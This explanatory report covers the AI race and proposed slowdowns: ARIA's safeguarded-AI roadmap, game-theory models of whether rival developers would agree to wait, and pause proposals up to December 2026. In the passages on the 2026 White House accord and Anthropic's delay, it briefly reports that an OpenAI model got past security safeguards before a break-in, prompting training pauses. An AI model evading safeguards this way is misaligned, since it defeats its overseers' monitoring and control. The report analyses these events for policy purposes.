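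When there is no deal, a country faces the coin toss only if it stays in the coalition. If A valued leaving to build its own AI at 78, an offer worth 75 would not keep it in. The reports in the review step are meant to help members compare the deal with leaving, but the bargaining method alone does not guarantee that a member will prefer the deal to racing.

### The roadmap and what became of it

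Kolly and Segerie included a roadmap in an annex, much of which Dalrymple wrote. It assumed that everything would go as fast as possible.

| Stage | Planned date | Planned work | What had happened by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Third quarter of 2023 | Small research experiments | The theory went ahead later, at ARIA; some experiments had not happened two years on |
| 2 | Fourth quarter of 2023 | First projects inside AI laboratories | Dalrymple went to ARIA instead |
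| 3 | Late 2024 or 2025, and no later than 2028 | Laboratories agree together to invest more in the architecture | Public funding and a joint position paper, but no such agreement |
| 4 | By 2029 | An international consortium to build the architecture | No consortium; ARIA has changed its aim |

In their annex, Kolly and Segerie call the agreement among laboratories "the critical thing". They explain that reaching the consortium by 2029 was supposed to keep the plan from feeling like a slowdown to people who want AI to advance quickly. The date therefore depended partly on what those people would accept and is not an estimate of how long the research would take.

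In a later review of the article, one of its two authors judged the project on track in its non-technical aspects but not in its technical ones. The author counted stage 3 as "almost here" because Dalrymple had secured ARIA funding and published a position paper with well-known co-authors. That is too generous, because the roadmap lists such a paper as something the laboratories would need to see before committing, and the review names no laboratory that had committed. ARIA's money paid for research but placed no obligation on developers.

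The first stage is harder to assess. Its most important task was to develop a common mathematical language for world models, and ARIA later funded 22 theory teams to work on one, including a team led by Kosoy. In July 2026 Dalrymple expected the resulting document, hundreds of pages long, to come out that September, and useful tools to follow at the end of 2027. But the reviewer found no sign of a planned demonstration in a toy version of the video game *Super Mario*, or of the AI-guided proof search. The lack of prototypes was the reviewer's main reason for not recommending this kind of agenda to policymakers. Another commenter pointed out that ARIA later asked for a video-game demonstration in a funding call.

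The plan to work with the most advanced AI came closest to happening through an £18 million grant that ARIA meant to award to a non-profit organisation for machine-learning research. ARIA cancelled the grant and put the money into mathematical tools instead. ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) attributed the decision to the speed of frontier AI progress and concluded that better mathematical tools for the next generation of AI would achieve more than specialised AI systems. In its May 2026 thesis, ARIA added that timely international consensus on a gatekeeper for powerful AI had become less likely, and that it would concentrate on making society more resilient instead. Its first applications are in cybersecurity, where its work doesn't depend on anyone else waiting.

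The bargaining solver remains a research topic. ARIA invited proposals on how a group could handle "irreconcilable differences" in goals and attitudes to risk, then funded six teams to connect specifications with social values and governance. The 2026 thesis still lists bargaining methods as a topic of interest, including methods for cases where participants' preferences are partly unknown. Stakeholders would be much easier to identify for a power grid or a clinical trial than for the whole world.

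### Is a shared project easier to join than a slowdown?

Kolly and Segerie admired the plan but called it crazy. Their main practical objection was that training a system this way would be slow and expensive, so the major laboratories would have to agree to stop developing ever larger models for at least a year, and perhaps longer if the simulation needed a lot of computation. They gave no calculation for the one-year figure. It is best read as a minimum for the training alone, since the roadmap puts six years between the first experiments and the consortium.

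Kolly and Segerie thought that only AI close to AGI could help write such a world model, and AI that advanced might be able to improve itself. The laboratories would therefore have to halt just when continuing looked most profitable. If AGI arrived early, or one major laboratory refused to halt, the plan could fail quickly.

Their other political objection was about the stakeholders, which could be countries, companies, religions, ethnic groups or generations, including people not yet born. Someone would have to decide who speaks for each of them, how much weight each gets, and how to measure its gains and losses. In the example above, with only two parties, a change in the coin toss alone reduced B's value by a fifth. The members would have to decide which weights are fair, because the solver only applies the weights they give it.

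In a reply in the same annex, Dalrymple argued that decision-makers will find it easier to join a coalition to build something safer if its plan for governing the finished system would leave everyone better off than they are now. A shared project gives them something to aim for and lets governments justify rules on AI as a matter of fairness as well as safety. He also thought the parts of the architecture suited the strengths of different laboratories, so many companies and countries could contribute, as they did to the International Space Station. Kolly and Segerie agreed that such a project would be easier to pitch than a slowdown.

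He attached two conditions. The decision-makers have to believe that even the winner of the race faces a real chance of catastrophe, and the proposal has to specify who would hold the bargaining power. He mentioned elected representatives and citizens' assemblies as possibilities but didn't say how much bargaining power each would have.

By 2026 Dalrymple thought that the first condition did not hold. He told The Cognitive Revolution that coordination would be easy if everyone believed the risk of catastrophe was 50 per cent or more, but that belief in a very high risk was not widespread and had been declining since about 2024. He also pointed to China's effort to make its own advanced chipmaking machines. He concluded that a general slowdown was no longer politically feasible, though a serious warning incident could change that. He still considered the containment method technically possible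 for tasks whose hazards people can specify.

The record supports a narrower version of his reply. The project attracted a public funder, dozens of researchers and some of the best-known names in the field, which a bare request to stop might not have done. None of them had to give up a lead in AI to take part, whereas the laboratories did. The project offered laboratories a share in a future system in return for waiting, but if that system really protected everyone, it would also protect a laboratory that stayed outside. This doesn't show that a bare slowdown would have done better. The reviewer found international coordination an even bigger obstacle than expected, but thought this was true of every plan.

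### Other multinational projects

More recent designs are more specific about who may join, and they differ sharply on what happens to everyone else. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) proposes an "Intelsat for AGI", modelled on the international satellite organisation. Its nine founding members would be the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, plus four countries essential to the supply of advanced chips (the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany). Other countries, including China, could buy in later.

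Members vote in proportion to their shares in the project. The United States holds 52 per cent, enough to make ordinary decisions alone. Major decisions, such as when to deploy a model, require two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. The author concedes that the membership is "unrepresentative and unjust" to most of the world's population, but defends it as possibly the only feasible way to get meaningful international control.

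Forethought's design also openly restrains outsiders. Under the draft treaty, members may not train a model with more than 10²⁷ FLOP, the same figure as Aguirre's cap, unless the project approves. Non-members who respect the limit and do not attack members get a share of the profits and access to some of the project's models. Those who break the limit lose all AI-related trade. The project would fund training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than anyone would otherwise attempt. The author accepts that this would bring AGI forward, in exchange for a monopoly that could pause for a few months when it mattered.

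Abecassis, Barry and colleagues (2025), including Segerie and Bengio, propose almost the opposite membership in *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*. Their partnership is for "bridge powers", countries with substantial AI talent and computing power but not enough to compete alone with the United States or China. The members would pool their computers, researchers and data to reach the frontier, mainly to avoid depending on American or Chinese systems. They would commit to responsible development, but the blueprint sets no requirements for non-members.

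On its own, such a partnership would add another developer to the race. It might still help bring about a project with restraints. Forethought lists a rival AGI programme among the threats that other democracies could use to draw the United States into a joint programme. The threat would work only if the rival programme were good enough to worry Washington and the partnership were willing to give it up.

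## How to test whether rival developers would agree to wait

Whether a rival agrees to wait depends on what it would gain by waiting and what it expects the others to do. Dalrymple's 2024 thesis for ARIA models this as a game between two players, either companies or countries, who each choose once without knowing the other's choice. The game leaves out most of politics, but a reader can use its few numbers to work out how long a player would agree to wait and which beliefs the answer depends on.

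### The choices and the payoffs

A player who waits follows the strategy Dalrymple calls "safe design", using superhuman AI only inside systems with quantitative safety guarantees until the acute risk period is over. A player who races follows the strategy he calls "mainstream", developing AI without that restriction. One of the two players wins the race, and the winner's design determines the chance of an accident, a catastrophe that leaves both with nothing.

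| Quantity | Value in the thesis |
|---|---|
| Chance of an accident if safe design wins | 0.6% |
| Chance of an accident if mainstream AI wins | 50% |
| Chance that a player who waits beats one who races | 5% |
| What the loser keeps if mainstream AI wins without an accident | 10% of the winner's value |
| What the loser keeps if safe design wins | At least 99% of the winner's value |
| Discount factor γ | 1/1.0533 per year |

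If both players make the same choice, each wins half the time. Dalrymple chose the 50 per cent accident risk as the least confident figure available, not as a forecast. It limits how wrong he could be if mainstream AI turned out to be certainly safe or certainly catastrophic.

Waiting costs money. For T years the restricted systems earn only a fraction α0 of what unrestricted AI would earn, and after that they earn the full amount. The discount factor makes later income worth less, at a rate Dalrymple took from US interest rates at the time (5.33 per cent). Over the whole future, safe design keeps this share of mainstream AI's value:

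α = γ^T + (1 − γ^T) × α0

In the worked example, the restriction lasts ten years and α0 is 16.9 per cent. Since γ^10 is about 0.595, α is 0.595 + 0.405 × 0.169, or 66 per cent, as the thesis states. The thesis also gives α0 as 16.6 per cent in a caption and as 20 per cent in the description of the main chart in ARIA's accessible edition. The difference hardly matters, because α is between 66 and 68 per cent with any of these values.

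A player's expected payoffs, on a scale from 0 for an accident to 1 for winning safely with mainstream AI, are then:

| | The other waits | The other races |
|---|---|---|
| This player waits | 0.66 | 0.08 |
| This player races | 0.51 | 0.28 |

The 0.51, for example, is what a player gets by racing against a rival who waits. The racing player wins 95 per cent of the time and avoids an accident in half of those cases, which is worth 0.475. In the other 5 per cent, it gets a share of the rival's safe system, which adds 0.03.

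### Deadlock, prisoner's dilemma and stag hunt

A pair of choices is a *Nash equilibrium* if neither player would do better by changing only its own choice. Which equilibria exist depends on how much value safe design keeps. With a 50 per cent accident risk, there are three possibilities.

| Game | What the players prefer | Value of α | Length of the wait if α0 is 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadlock | Both would rather race together than wait together | Below 28% | More than 27 years |
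| Prisoner's dilemma | Both would rather wait together, but each does better by racing whatever the other does | 28% to 50.5% | 14 to 27 years |
| Stag hunt | Each does best by waiting if the other waits, and by racing if the other races | Above 50.5% | Less than 14 years |

The worked example is a stag hunt, because 0.66 is more than 0.51 and 0.28 is more than 0.08. The name comes from a story about two hunters who can catch a stag only together, though either can catch a rabbit alone. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), by Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman, calls the same structure a trust dilemma and argues that it describes a race to superintelligence better than the prisoner's dilemma does. If the accident risk is extreme, about 93 per cent in the worked example, the players are in a fourth game, which Dalrymple calls "no conflict", where each would wait even if it knew the other was racing.

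The chart description in the accessible edition can mislead here. It defines the stag hunt region as 14 years or less and 50 per cent or more of unrestricted value, but places a point at 13 years and 6 per cent inside that region. The boundary is a curve. A player needs an α0 of about 50 per cent only if the restriction lasts almost forever, and an α0 near zero is enough for a 13-year wait.

### How long a player would wait

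Let m be the chance that mainstream AI causes no accident and s the same chance for safe design. If the other player is waiting, waiting is worth sα, ignoring the 1 per cent that the loser of a safe race gives up. Racing wins with probability 0.95 and otherwise leaves the player with a share of the safe system, so waiting is the better choice when

sα > 0.95m + 0.05sα

The 0.95 cancels, leaving α > m/s. The share of the value that safe design keeps must exceed the ratio of the two chances of avoiding an accident.

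The test doesn't depend on how likely a racer is to beat a player who waits, or on how badly the loser of a mainstream race does, although Dalrymple gives numbers for both. *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, reports the same result for a similar model and uses it to argue against the common claim that nobody can stop because losing to China would be so bad. But a player who doubts that the other will wait does have to consider how bad losing would be.

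The rule also gives the longest wait a player would accept if it were sure the other would wait too. ARIA does not publish these limits. They are calculated here from its formula and parameters, including the 1 per cent ignored above.

| Chance of an accident from mainstream AI | Longest wait if α0 is 5% | If α0 is 20% | If α0 is 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 14.2 years | 18.5 years | 87 years |
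| 20% | 4.3 years | 5.3 years | 9.3 years |
| 15% | 3.1 years | 3.7 years | 6.4 years |
| 10% | 1.9 years | 2.3 years | 3.8 years |
| 5% | 0.8 years | 1.0 years | 1.6 years |

The top left figure matches the boundary of about 14 years in the thesis. The rest of the column shows how much that boundary depends on the 50 per cent accident risk. Few AI decision-makers have publicly put the risk that high. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, settled on 15 per cent after reviewing surveys of researchers, which would support a wait of about three years. In July 2026, The Cognitive Revolution reported that Dalrymple had lowered his own estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe to 5 per cent. That estimate presumably allows for the safeguards he expects people to adopt, so it can't directly replace the 50 per cent. But a player who believed that mainstream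 AI carried a 5 per cent risk would wait about ten months.

Patience matters almost as much. At a discount rate of 1 per cent, which Dalrymple also tries, a player who sees a 10 per cent risk would accept a wait of ten years instead of two. At a discount rate of 10 per cent, which is closer to what investors in a risky company might demand, even a player who sees a 50 per cent risk would accept less than eight years. A government that plans for future generations might therefore agree to a wait that a company would refuse.

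### Changing what rivals believe

Dalrymple expected the players to start out in a deadlock rather than a stag hunt, because he thought they saw a wait of 30 years during which safe design would earn 3 per cent of unrestricted AI's value. The thesis's "most aspirational" theory of change was to create a worldwide scientific consensus that there is a workable way to use frontier AI only inside systems with quantitative guarantees, and that such systems could eventually defend humanity against rogue AI. Scientists would also have to agree that this would take less than 15 years and yield more than 5 per cent of unrestricted value along the way. A successful programme would move beliefs to 13 years and 6 per cent, while the reality might be better, at ten years and between 17 and 20 per cent.

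By the formula, the change in beliefs would raise α from 23 to 54 per cent, just enough for a stag hunt. Nearly all of the rise comes from the shorter wait. Cutting the expected wait from 30 to 13 years would produce a stag hunt even if the expected economic share stayed at 3 per cent. Doubling the share to 6 per cent would lengthen the acceptable wait by only about eight months, so players who still expected to wait 30 years would stay in deadlock. The two conditions are also slightly too loose, because at exactly 15 years the share would have to be 8.6 per cent, not 5.

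This is awkward for the programme, which planned to persuade people with a demonstration. ARIA wanted to show an AI system outperforming existing operations in at least one area, such as balancing an electricity grid, where full use would be worth billions of pounds. A working grid controller would be good evidence about the economic share, but much weaker evidence about how many years it takes to protect the world from rogue AI, and the game depends mostly on that number.

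The later 2024 edition added plans for international collaboration. ARIA was exploring joint workshops, research visits, online working groups and information-sharing agreements. The modelling and proof-checking tools would be open source, partly so that players could use certificates from each other's AI systems to check that those systems complied with international norms. The machine-learning work would stay in one secure British organisation, which could share what partners needed to make their systems compatible and safe.

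These plans gave priority to countries whose citizens are exempt from the security clearance Britain requires for sensitive research, a group that includes the United States but not China. ARIA could reasonably start with allies, but the consensus it hoped for would have to include China, the rival that American developers most often cite as a reason not to wait.

### The equilibrium in which everyone races

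Even if beliefs changed as Dalrymple hoped, developers might still race. In a stag hunt, racing is the best response to a rival who races, so two players who both prefer to wait can still race because neither trusts the other to wait.

The payoffs determine how confident a player must be that the other will wait. If the player puts that probability at p, waiting is worth 0.66p + 0.08(1 − p) and racing is worth 0.51p + 0.28(1 − p), so waiting is better only if p is above 57 per cent. With the beliefs the programme aimed to create (13 years and 6 per cent), p would have to be above 87 per cent, because the gain from waiting together is small and the loss from waiting alone is unchanged. A plan can therefore pass the test for a stag hunt and still be unlikely to succeed.

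*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models states racing to AGI and describes a "suicide region" in which they race even though they expect to lose by it, because coming second would be worse. It argues that voluntary pause agreements are unlikely to work because they leave the payoffs unchanged. That objection is decisive in a prisoner's dilemma. In a stag hunt, however, an agreement can work without changing any payoff if it convinces each player that the other will wait. *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma* goes further and argues that in a stag hunt a treaty would strictly need only verification and assurance, not enforcement.

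Dalrymple's players choose once, but real developers can watch each other and respond. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two profit-seeking firms that can speed up, slow down or stop at any moment. Safety research advances at a constant rate, and a disaster becomes possible only when the leading firm's AI gets ahead of that research. In the pacing equilibrium, when both firms are level with safety research, they advance at its speed. In the racing equilibrium, both always go as fast as they can.

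Which equilibrium exists depends on the *effective hazard*, the constant rate of disaster that would make racing as valuable as it actually is. Let *g* be the speed of safety research as a fraction of the firms' top speed, *a* be the rate at which a firm's own progress raises its profits, and *b* be the rate at which its rival's progress lowers them.

- Below (1 − g)(a − b), firms that start level with safety research cannot sustain permanent pacing, and racing is an equilibrium.
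- Between (1 − g)(a − b) and (1 − g)a, both equilibria exist.
- Above (1 − g)a, pacing is an equilibrium and racing is not, because a leader gains by slowing down for a while even against a rival that never slows.

One of their examples falls in the middle range. Against a rival that always races, the leader's payoff is 0.3396 if it slows down and 0.3448 if it keeps racing. This small difference is enough to keep both firms racing, although both would be better off if both paced. So the ability to respond does not remove the bad equilibrium at moderate levels of risk.

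### Disagreement about the risk

Both of Dalrymple's players use the same estimates. Suppose instead that one thinks mainstream AI has a 50 per cent chance of causing an accident and the other thinks 10 per cent. In the worked example, the less worried player expects a payoff of 0.89 from racing against a rival who waits and 0.66 from waiting, so it races. It would also race if its rival did. The more worried player can predict this, so its best reply is to race too, for an expected payoff of 0.28 instead of 0.08. Both players would accept a slowdown only if it were no longer than the less worried player will tolerate, which is about two years in this case.

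Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) modelled the race for RAND, an American research organisation, in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*. They assume that both countries see the same benefits and risks, and conclude that incentives will favour acceleration until countries can coordinate on the basis of common knowledge of the risks. Each government would have to be worried, know that the other was worried, and know that the other was aware of its worry.

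Players can also disagree about how bad a catastrophe would be, even if they agree on how likely it is. Dalrymple sets the value of an accident at zero and says this loses no generality. But under the formula for α, a year in which AI earns nothing also has a value of zero. Human extinction is therefore no worse in the game than never earning anything from AI, and anyone who thinks extinction is worse should be willing to wait longer than the table suggests.

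How much longer a player would wait depends on how bad a catastrophe is relative to how good winning is, with both measured against earning nothing. Take a player who sees a 10 per cent risk of catastrophe and expects to keep 5 per cent of the value while waiting. If a catastrophe is as bad as winning is good, the longest acceptable wait rises from about two years to about four. If it is nine times as bad, the player would wait for more than half a century. The LessWrong post has a similar threshold. A 10 per cent risk is enough for a stag hunt if a catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, and a 1 per cent risk is enough if it is 99 times as bad.

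This is probably the best reason to think that the table is too pessimistic, but it depends on what leaders care about. A commenter on the post pointed out that a leader might hope to escape ageing and death through superintelligence, which would make winning soon worth far more to that leader than in the calculation. Someone judging a plan should therefore ask leaders both how likely they think a catastrophe is and how much they would give up to avoid it.

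### Unequal leads and the division of the prize

In Dalrymple's game, a player's lead does not affect the longest wait it would accept if it trusted the other player to wait, because the chance of winning cancels out of the rule that sets this limit. But a leader needs more trust. A player that would win four times out of five if both raced would have to be 69 per cent sure that the other will wait, compared with 57 per cent for an evenly matched player.

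The lead matters so little because the players share the benefits of safe design almost equally. If the loser of a safe race kept less than about half of what the winner got, the worked example would become a prisoner's dilemma. With the beliefs the programme hoped to create, the loser would have to keep at least 86 per cent to avoid one. Waiting is therefore rational partly because of the bargain over control in the Open Agency Architecture, and a plan that leaves this bargain for later has not shown that rivals would agree to wait.

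Roussel, Aguirre and colleagues model a pause during which states keep competing for the prize. In the model, racing carries a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe. C measures how bad a catastrophe is relative to how good it is to win safely, so C = 2 means it is twice as bad. Their formulas give the following results when the winner takes everything and the states know fairly well who is ahead.

| | Two equal states | One state would win 88% of the time if both paused |
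|---|---|---|
| Both race | C below 1.6 | C below 1.4 |
| The leader pauses and the laggard races | Never | C from 1.4 to 3.6 |
| Either both pause or both race | C from 1.6 to 8.9 | Never |
| Both pause | C above 8.9 | C above 3.6 |

A clear lead can therefore help or hinder an agreement to pause, depending on C. If C is 2, two equal states could agree to pause, but a laggard facing a confident leader would race, because it could catch up while the leader held back. If C is 5, the leader would pause whatever the laggard did, and the laggard would then prefer to pause too. If the loser keeps 30 per cent of the prize, equal states can agree to pause once C reaches 0.8, which again favours plans that share the benefits.

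In Fudenberg and Koh's pacing equilibrium, the follower never slows down while it is behind. If the leader slows at all, it lets the follower catch up, and then both pace together. If safety research is too far behind, the leader prefers to keep its lead and race forever. Developers who want this kind of slowdown have to negotiate it before safety research falls too far behind AI, and the leader has to be willing to give up its lead.

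### More players and secret racing

Waiting becomes more fragile with more players, because one racer can spoil it for everyone. As a rough illustration, suppose five developers decide independently, with the same payoffs as in the two-player example. To be 57 per cent sure that all four others will wait, a developer has to be about 87 per cent sure of each. With the hoped-for beliefs, it has to be 96 per cent sure of each. Roussel and colleagues also expect more players to make a stable moratorium less likely, though they have not modelled this.

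Dalrymple assumes that only the winner's AI can cause an accident. If a loser's AI could cause one too, each additional racer would increase the danger to all of them, and waiting would look better compared with an unrestricted race. The players would then have a stronger reason to want an agreement, but they wouldn't be any easier to trust.

Secret racing weakens trust in the same way. In the worked example, a player who thinks there is more than a 43 per cent chance that its rival will cheat should race, even if the rival has signed an agreement. Fudenberg and Koh model secrecy as a fixed delay between building an AI system internally and deploying it, when rivals first see it. At low risk, pacing cannot last however short the delay, while at high risk it can last with any delay. At intermediate risk, provided the hazard never rises too far, pacing can last only if the delay is short enough.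 With a longer delay, a firm can build so large a lead before anyone notices that its rival's response comes too late to deter it. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working inside the companies could shorten the delay.

### How the incentive changes during the wait

A developer that agrees to wait at the start may change its mind later. If the work stays on schedule, the developer's incentive to wait grows because fewer restricted years remain. If the estimate keeps slipping, so that 13 years still remain after five years of waiting, its incentive is no stronger than at the start.

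Success in ordinary safety research can also undermine the agreement. Suppose the players start with a 13-year wait, a 6 per cent economic share and a 50 per cent accident risk. If safety research cuts the accident risk from mainstream AI below about 33 per cent after five years, each player would again do better by racing than by waiting the remaining eight years, even though 33 per cent is still an enormous risk.

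In Fudenberg and Koh's game, faster safety research makes pacing easier to sustain. Their firms may develop AI as fast as safety research allows, so progress in safety also lets a patient firm earn more, whereas Dalrymple's players stay under the same restriction until the end. Rivals would have less reason to leave an agreement partway through if it relaxed the limits as the evidence of safety improved.

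## How the slowdowns proposed by 2026 compare with the years required

Dalrymple's worked example for ARIA lasts ten years, and he hoped to convince rivals that the wait would be less than 15 years. By December 2026, Anthropic had promised to wait 14 days before using a new leading model to help build the next one. Researchers have drafted slowdowns that would last a decade or more, but no government has adopted one. The Future of Life Institute's 2023 letter asked for a six-month pause, but the leading laboratories kept training larger models.

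### What the companies have agreed to

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed the break-in at Hugging Face, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". According to MLex's *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development* (2026), they asked the US government to support international work on the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Willison (2026) reported 1,324 signatures by 2 August, including OpenAI chief scientist Jakub Pachocki's.

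Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026) reported that the signatories wanted the means to slow down "if it ever becomes necessary", but they did not ask anyone to slow down yet. OpenAI backed the letter in similar terms and expected the need to arise "at some point in the future". Mowshowitz defended such preparation in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, arguing that without it, companies and governments will be unable to coordinate when they need to, or will have to use much worse methods. By then, OpenAI had already paused its model training once on its own. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the break-in had forced the pause, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

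On 29 September, President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists its four layers of control: monitoring of models during training and use, an internal team that checks the monitoring, an independent outside auditor, and a board committee that receives all the reports. The accord is voluntary and creates no new regulatory requirements, although Trump called it morally binding. *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* (Deutscher, 2026) notes that the companies already followed several of these practices, and that OpenAI's model had got past such a safeguard before the Hugging Face break-in.

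On 3 December the companies and Trump's AI task force agreed on deadlines for four of the accord's goals, according to Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). The companies are to hire outside auditors by 31 December, and Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, reported January dates for control standards and board reviews. None of these deadlines delays a model. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". Still, auditors with enough access could later check whether a company was keeping a promise to wait.

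Anthropic has gone further on its own. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced on 30 November that the company had postponed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model from November to January. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that the delay will last at least six weeks and that Anthropic will extend it if its safety and security work is not satisfactory by January. The separate 14-day wait begins when Anthropic finishes training a model that advances the frontier, and it covers only research aimed at improving future models.

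Anthropic has already used its delay to find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that more than 100 further technical staff are moving to alignment, security and safeguards. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that OpenAI also delayed training its most powerful models in September, after an internal model got around security safeguards. But neither company's decision binds its rivals. The day before Amodei's announcement, Google DeepMind attributed the latest leap in its Gemini models to self-improvement.

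### A wait of 60 to 90 days

Amodei wants Congress to impose a longer wait on the whole industry. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlines a law with five elements: risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators who work inside the companies, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and measures to pace the frontier more generally. The speed limit is a waiting period of "perhaps 60 to 90 days initially", during which a developer could not use a significantly more capable model to make future models more capable. A qualified government agency could later lengthen the period substantially.

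In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei writes that a pause made little sense to him in 2023 because nobody could say what to do with the extra time. Models were then too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently in the world, so studying them would have taught researchers little about controlling stronger ones. He thinks current models are worth studying, and that "even an extra year or two" before AI reaches critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk.

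Here is how each delay compares with the years in ARIA's thesis, if every day of delay counted in full.

| Delay | Share of ten years | Number needed for ten years | Number needed for 15 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's 14-day wait | 0.4% | 261 | 391 |
| Anthropic's six-week delay to pretraining | 1.1% | 87 | 130 |
| A 60-day wait | 1.6% | 61 | 91 |
| A 90-day wait | 2.5% | 41 | 61 |
| The six months requested in 2023 | 5% | 20 | 30 |

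These figures overstate the effect of the short waits, because a 90-day wait does not delay AI by 90 days each time. Writing for the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, Lifland (2026) modelled Amodei's waiting period in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*. He assumed that the rule took effect in January 2027 and applied to every incremental improvement in a model. In his model, AI able to automate AI research fully arrived about two months later than it otherwise would have, and AI able to do nearly all white-collar work arrived three and a half to five months later. These are medians with wide uncertainty. Even five months, the effect of the whole series of waits, is only about 4 per cent of ten years.

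This is because the rule holds back one use of the newest model while other work goes on. Researchers can keep improving AI with the previous model and start training the next. If each new model reaches them 90 days late, their tools are still 90 days out of date after forty models, not ten years. The loss does compound somewhat, since slower tools also make it slower to build better ones, which would explain why Lifland's second milestone is delayed more than his first.

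Lifland estimates that Anthropic's six-week delay to pretraining would set dangerous capabilities back by only two or three days, because the company's other research continues, though he thinks the actual delay would be slightly longer than modeled. If Anthropic kept to its 14-day wait throughout the period of rapid progress, the wait would push back the same two milestones by about two and four weeks.

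By Lifland's estimate, the waiting period alone would fall well short of even the one extra year that Amodei hopes for. But Amodei also wants the government to be able to block the training, internal use or release of a model that presents an unacceptable risk, and a block could last much longer than 90 days.

### Why forty short waits are not one long one

If a stricter rule paused all capability research for 90 days after each new model, safety research would need forty pauses before the first dangerous model to gain about ten years. If developers built only four more models before that one, the pauses would provide 360 days.

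The gaps between waits would also set back some research. An 18-month audit of a world model would need about six 90-day waits. Between waits, developers would build stronger models, and the auditors would have to work out what each new model could do that the last could not. For example, an auditor who had approved the package registry in OpenAI's test environment for a weaker agent might have to examine it again for a stronger one.

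Longer projects need time that is guaranteed in advance. A government that can count on only 90 days has little reason to set up an international body to approve safety specifications, and a researcher has little reason to leave a job for a five-year project that depends on the wait being renewed 19 times. An agreement that guaranteed five years at the outset would be more useful to both than 20 consecutive 90-day waits agreed one at a time.

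Other work, such as a proof checker or a model of how power flows through a grid, would still be useful after a laboratory trains a better chatbot. Amodei's rule, as he words it, restricts only the use of a new model to improve capabilities, so safety researchers could start using the model immediately. If AI help cut ten years of research to one, about four full 90-day waits would cover it. ARIA's ten-year figure dates from 2024, before AI systems could prove major theorems, so some shortening is plausible. Lifland doubts that AI help would shorten the research nearly enough. Even allowing for the companies' plans to speed up safety research with AI, he does not expect anyone to learn within a year or two how to align superintelligence with high confidence.

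### Proposals measured in years

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project published a plan to delay superintelligence until 2040. According to Axios' *First look*, the United States and China would agree to a "verified slowdown" as part of a deal among all the major powers. Companies in several countries would keep working towards superintelligence, but slowly and openly. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the plan's six authors, wants them to be transparent about everything except their model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.

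His co-author Thomas Larsen wants development to take "maybe a decade or so" instead of one year. That would add about nine years, close to ARIA's favourable case. Dalrymple's plan would have players keep to safe design during those years, whereas the AI Futures Project would let companies keep scaling up their models while outsiders check their work. The second plan would give verification researchers time and better AI tools, but they would also have to keep up with larger models.

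The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit organisation that considers superintelligence built with current methods likely to cause human extinction, has drafted a much stricter agreement. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, proposes that a coalition led by the United States and China ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, a thousandth of Aguirre's cap. Some freely downloadable models already exceed that limit. DeepSeek-R1 took about four times as much computation to train, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about five times. Developers would need approval and monitoring for training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP.

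The coalition would also prohibit research that advances towards superintelligence, including some work on algorithms. Scher and colleagues expect the halt to last "potentially decades", so theirs is the only one of these drafts that could comfortably cover Dalrymple's 15 years. Existing AI would stay in use, so a team working on guaranteed-safe AI could keep today's proof-finding systems but could not count on better ones if they required prohibited training or research.

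MIRI's researchers concede that the political will for their agreement does not exist. They also accept that it would reduce AI's benefits, end the American lead, impose costs on industry and create some risk of authoritarian abuse. They argue that even a 10 per cent chance of extinction justifies these drawbacks.

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would use American law instead of a treaty. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced it in September 2026. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, and pause advanced AI development. Congress has not passed it. The magazine Reason argued in November that the ban would criminalise AI that people already use, and reported that Casar's priority for the next Congress was a narrower ban on AI that builds better AI. A statute normally stays in force until legislators change it, so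 the ban could in principle last for the ten years, but it would not stop a developer in China.

### China and the charge of regulatory capture

How long developers can pause before a rival catches up depends on who else pauses. Amodei called Anthropic's six-week delay "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months, which is 5 per cent of a ten-year slowdown. If China paused too but nobody enforced the agreement elsewhere, the next closest developer would probably catch up in a couple of years, or about 20 per cent. The danger might take longer to arrive, because building superintelligence requires more than matching today's best models, but a ten-year slowdown would still need almost every country that could build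 advanced AI to take part.

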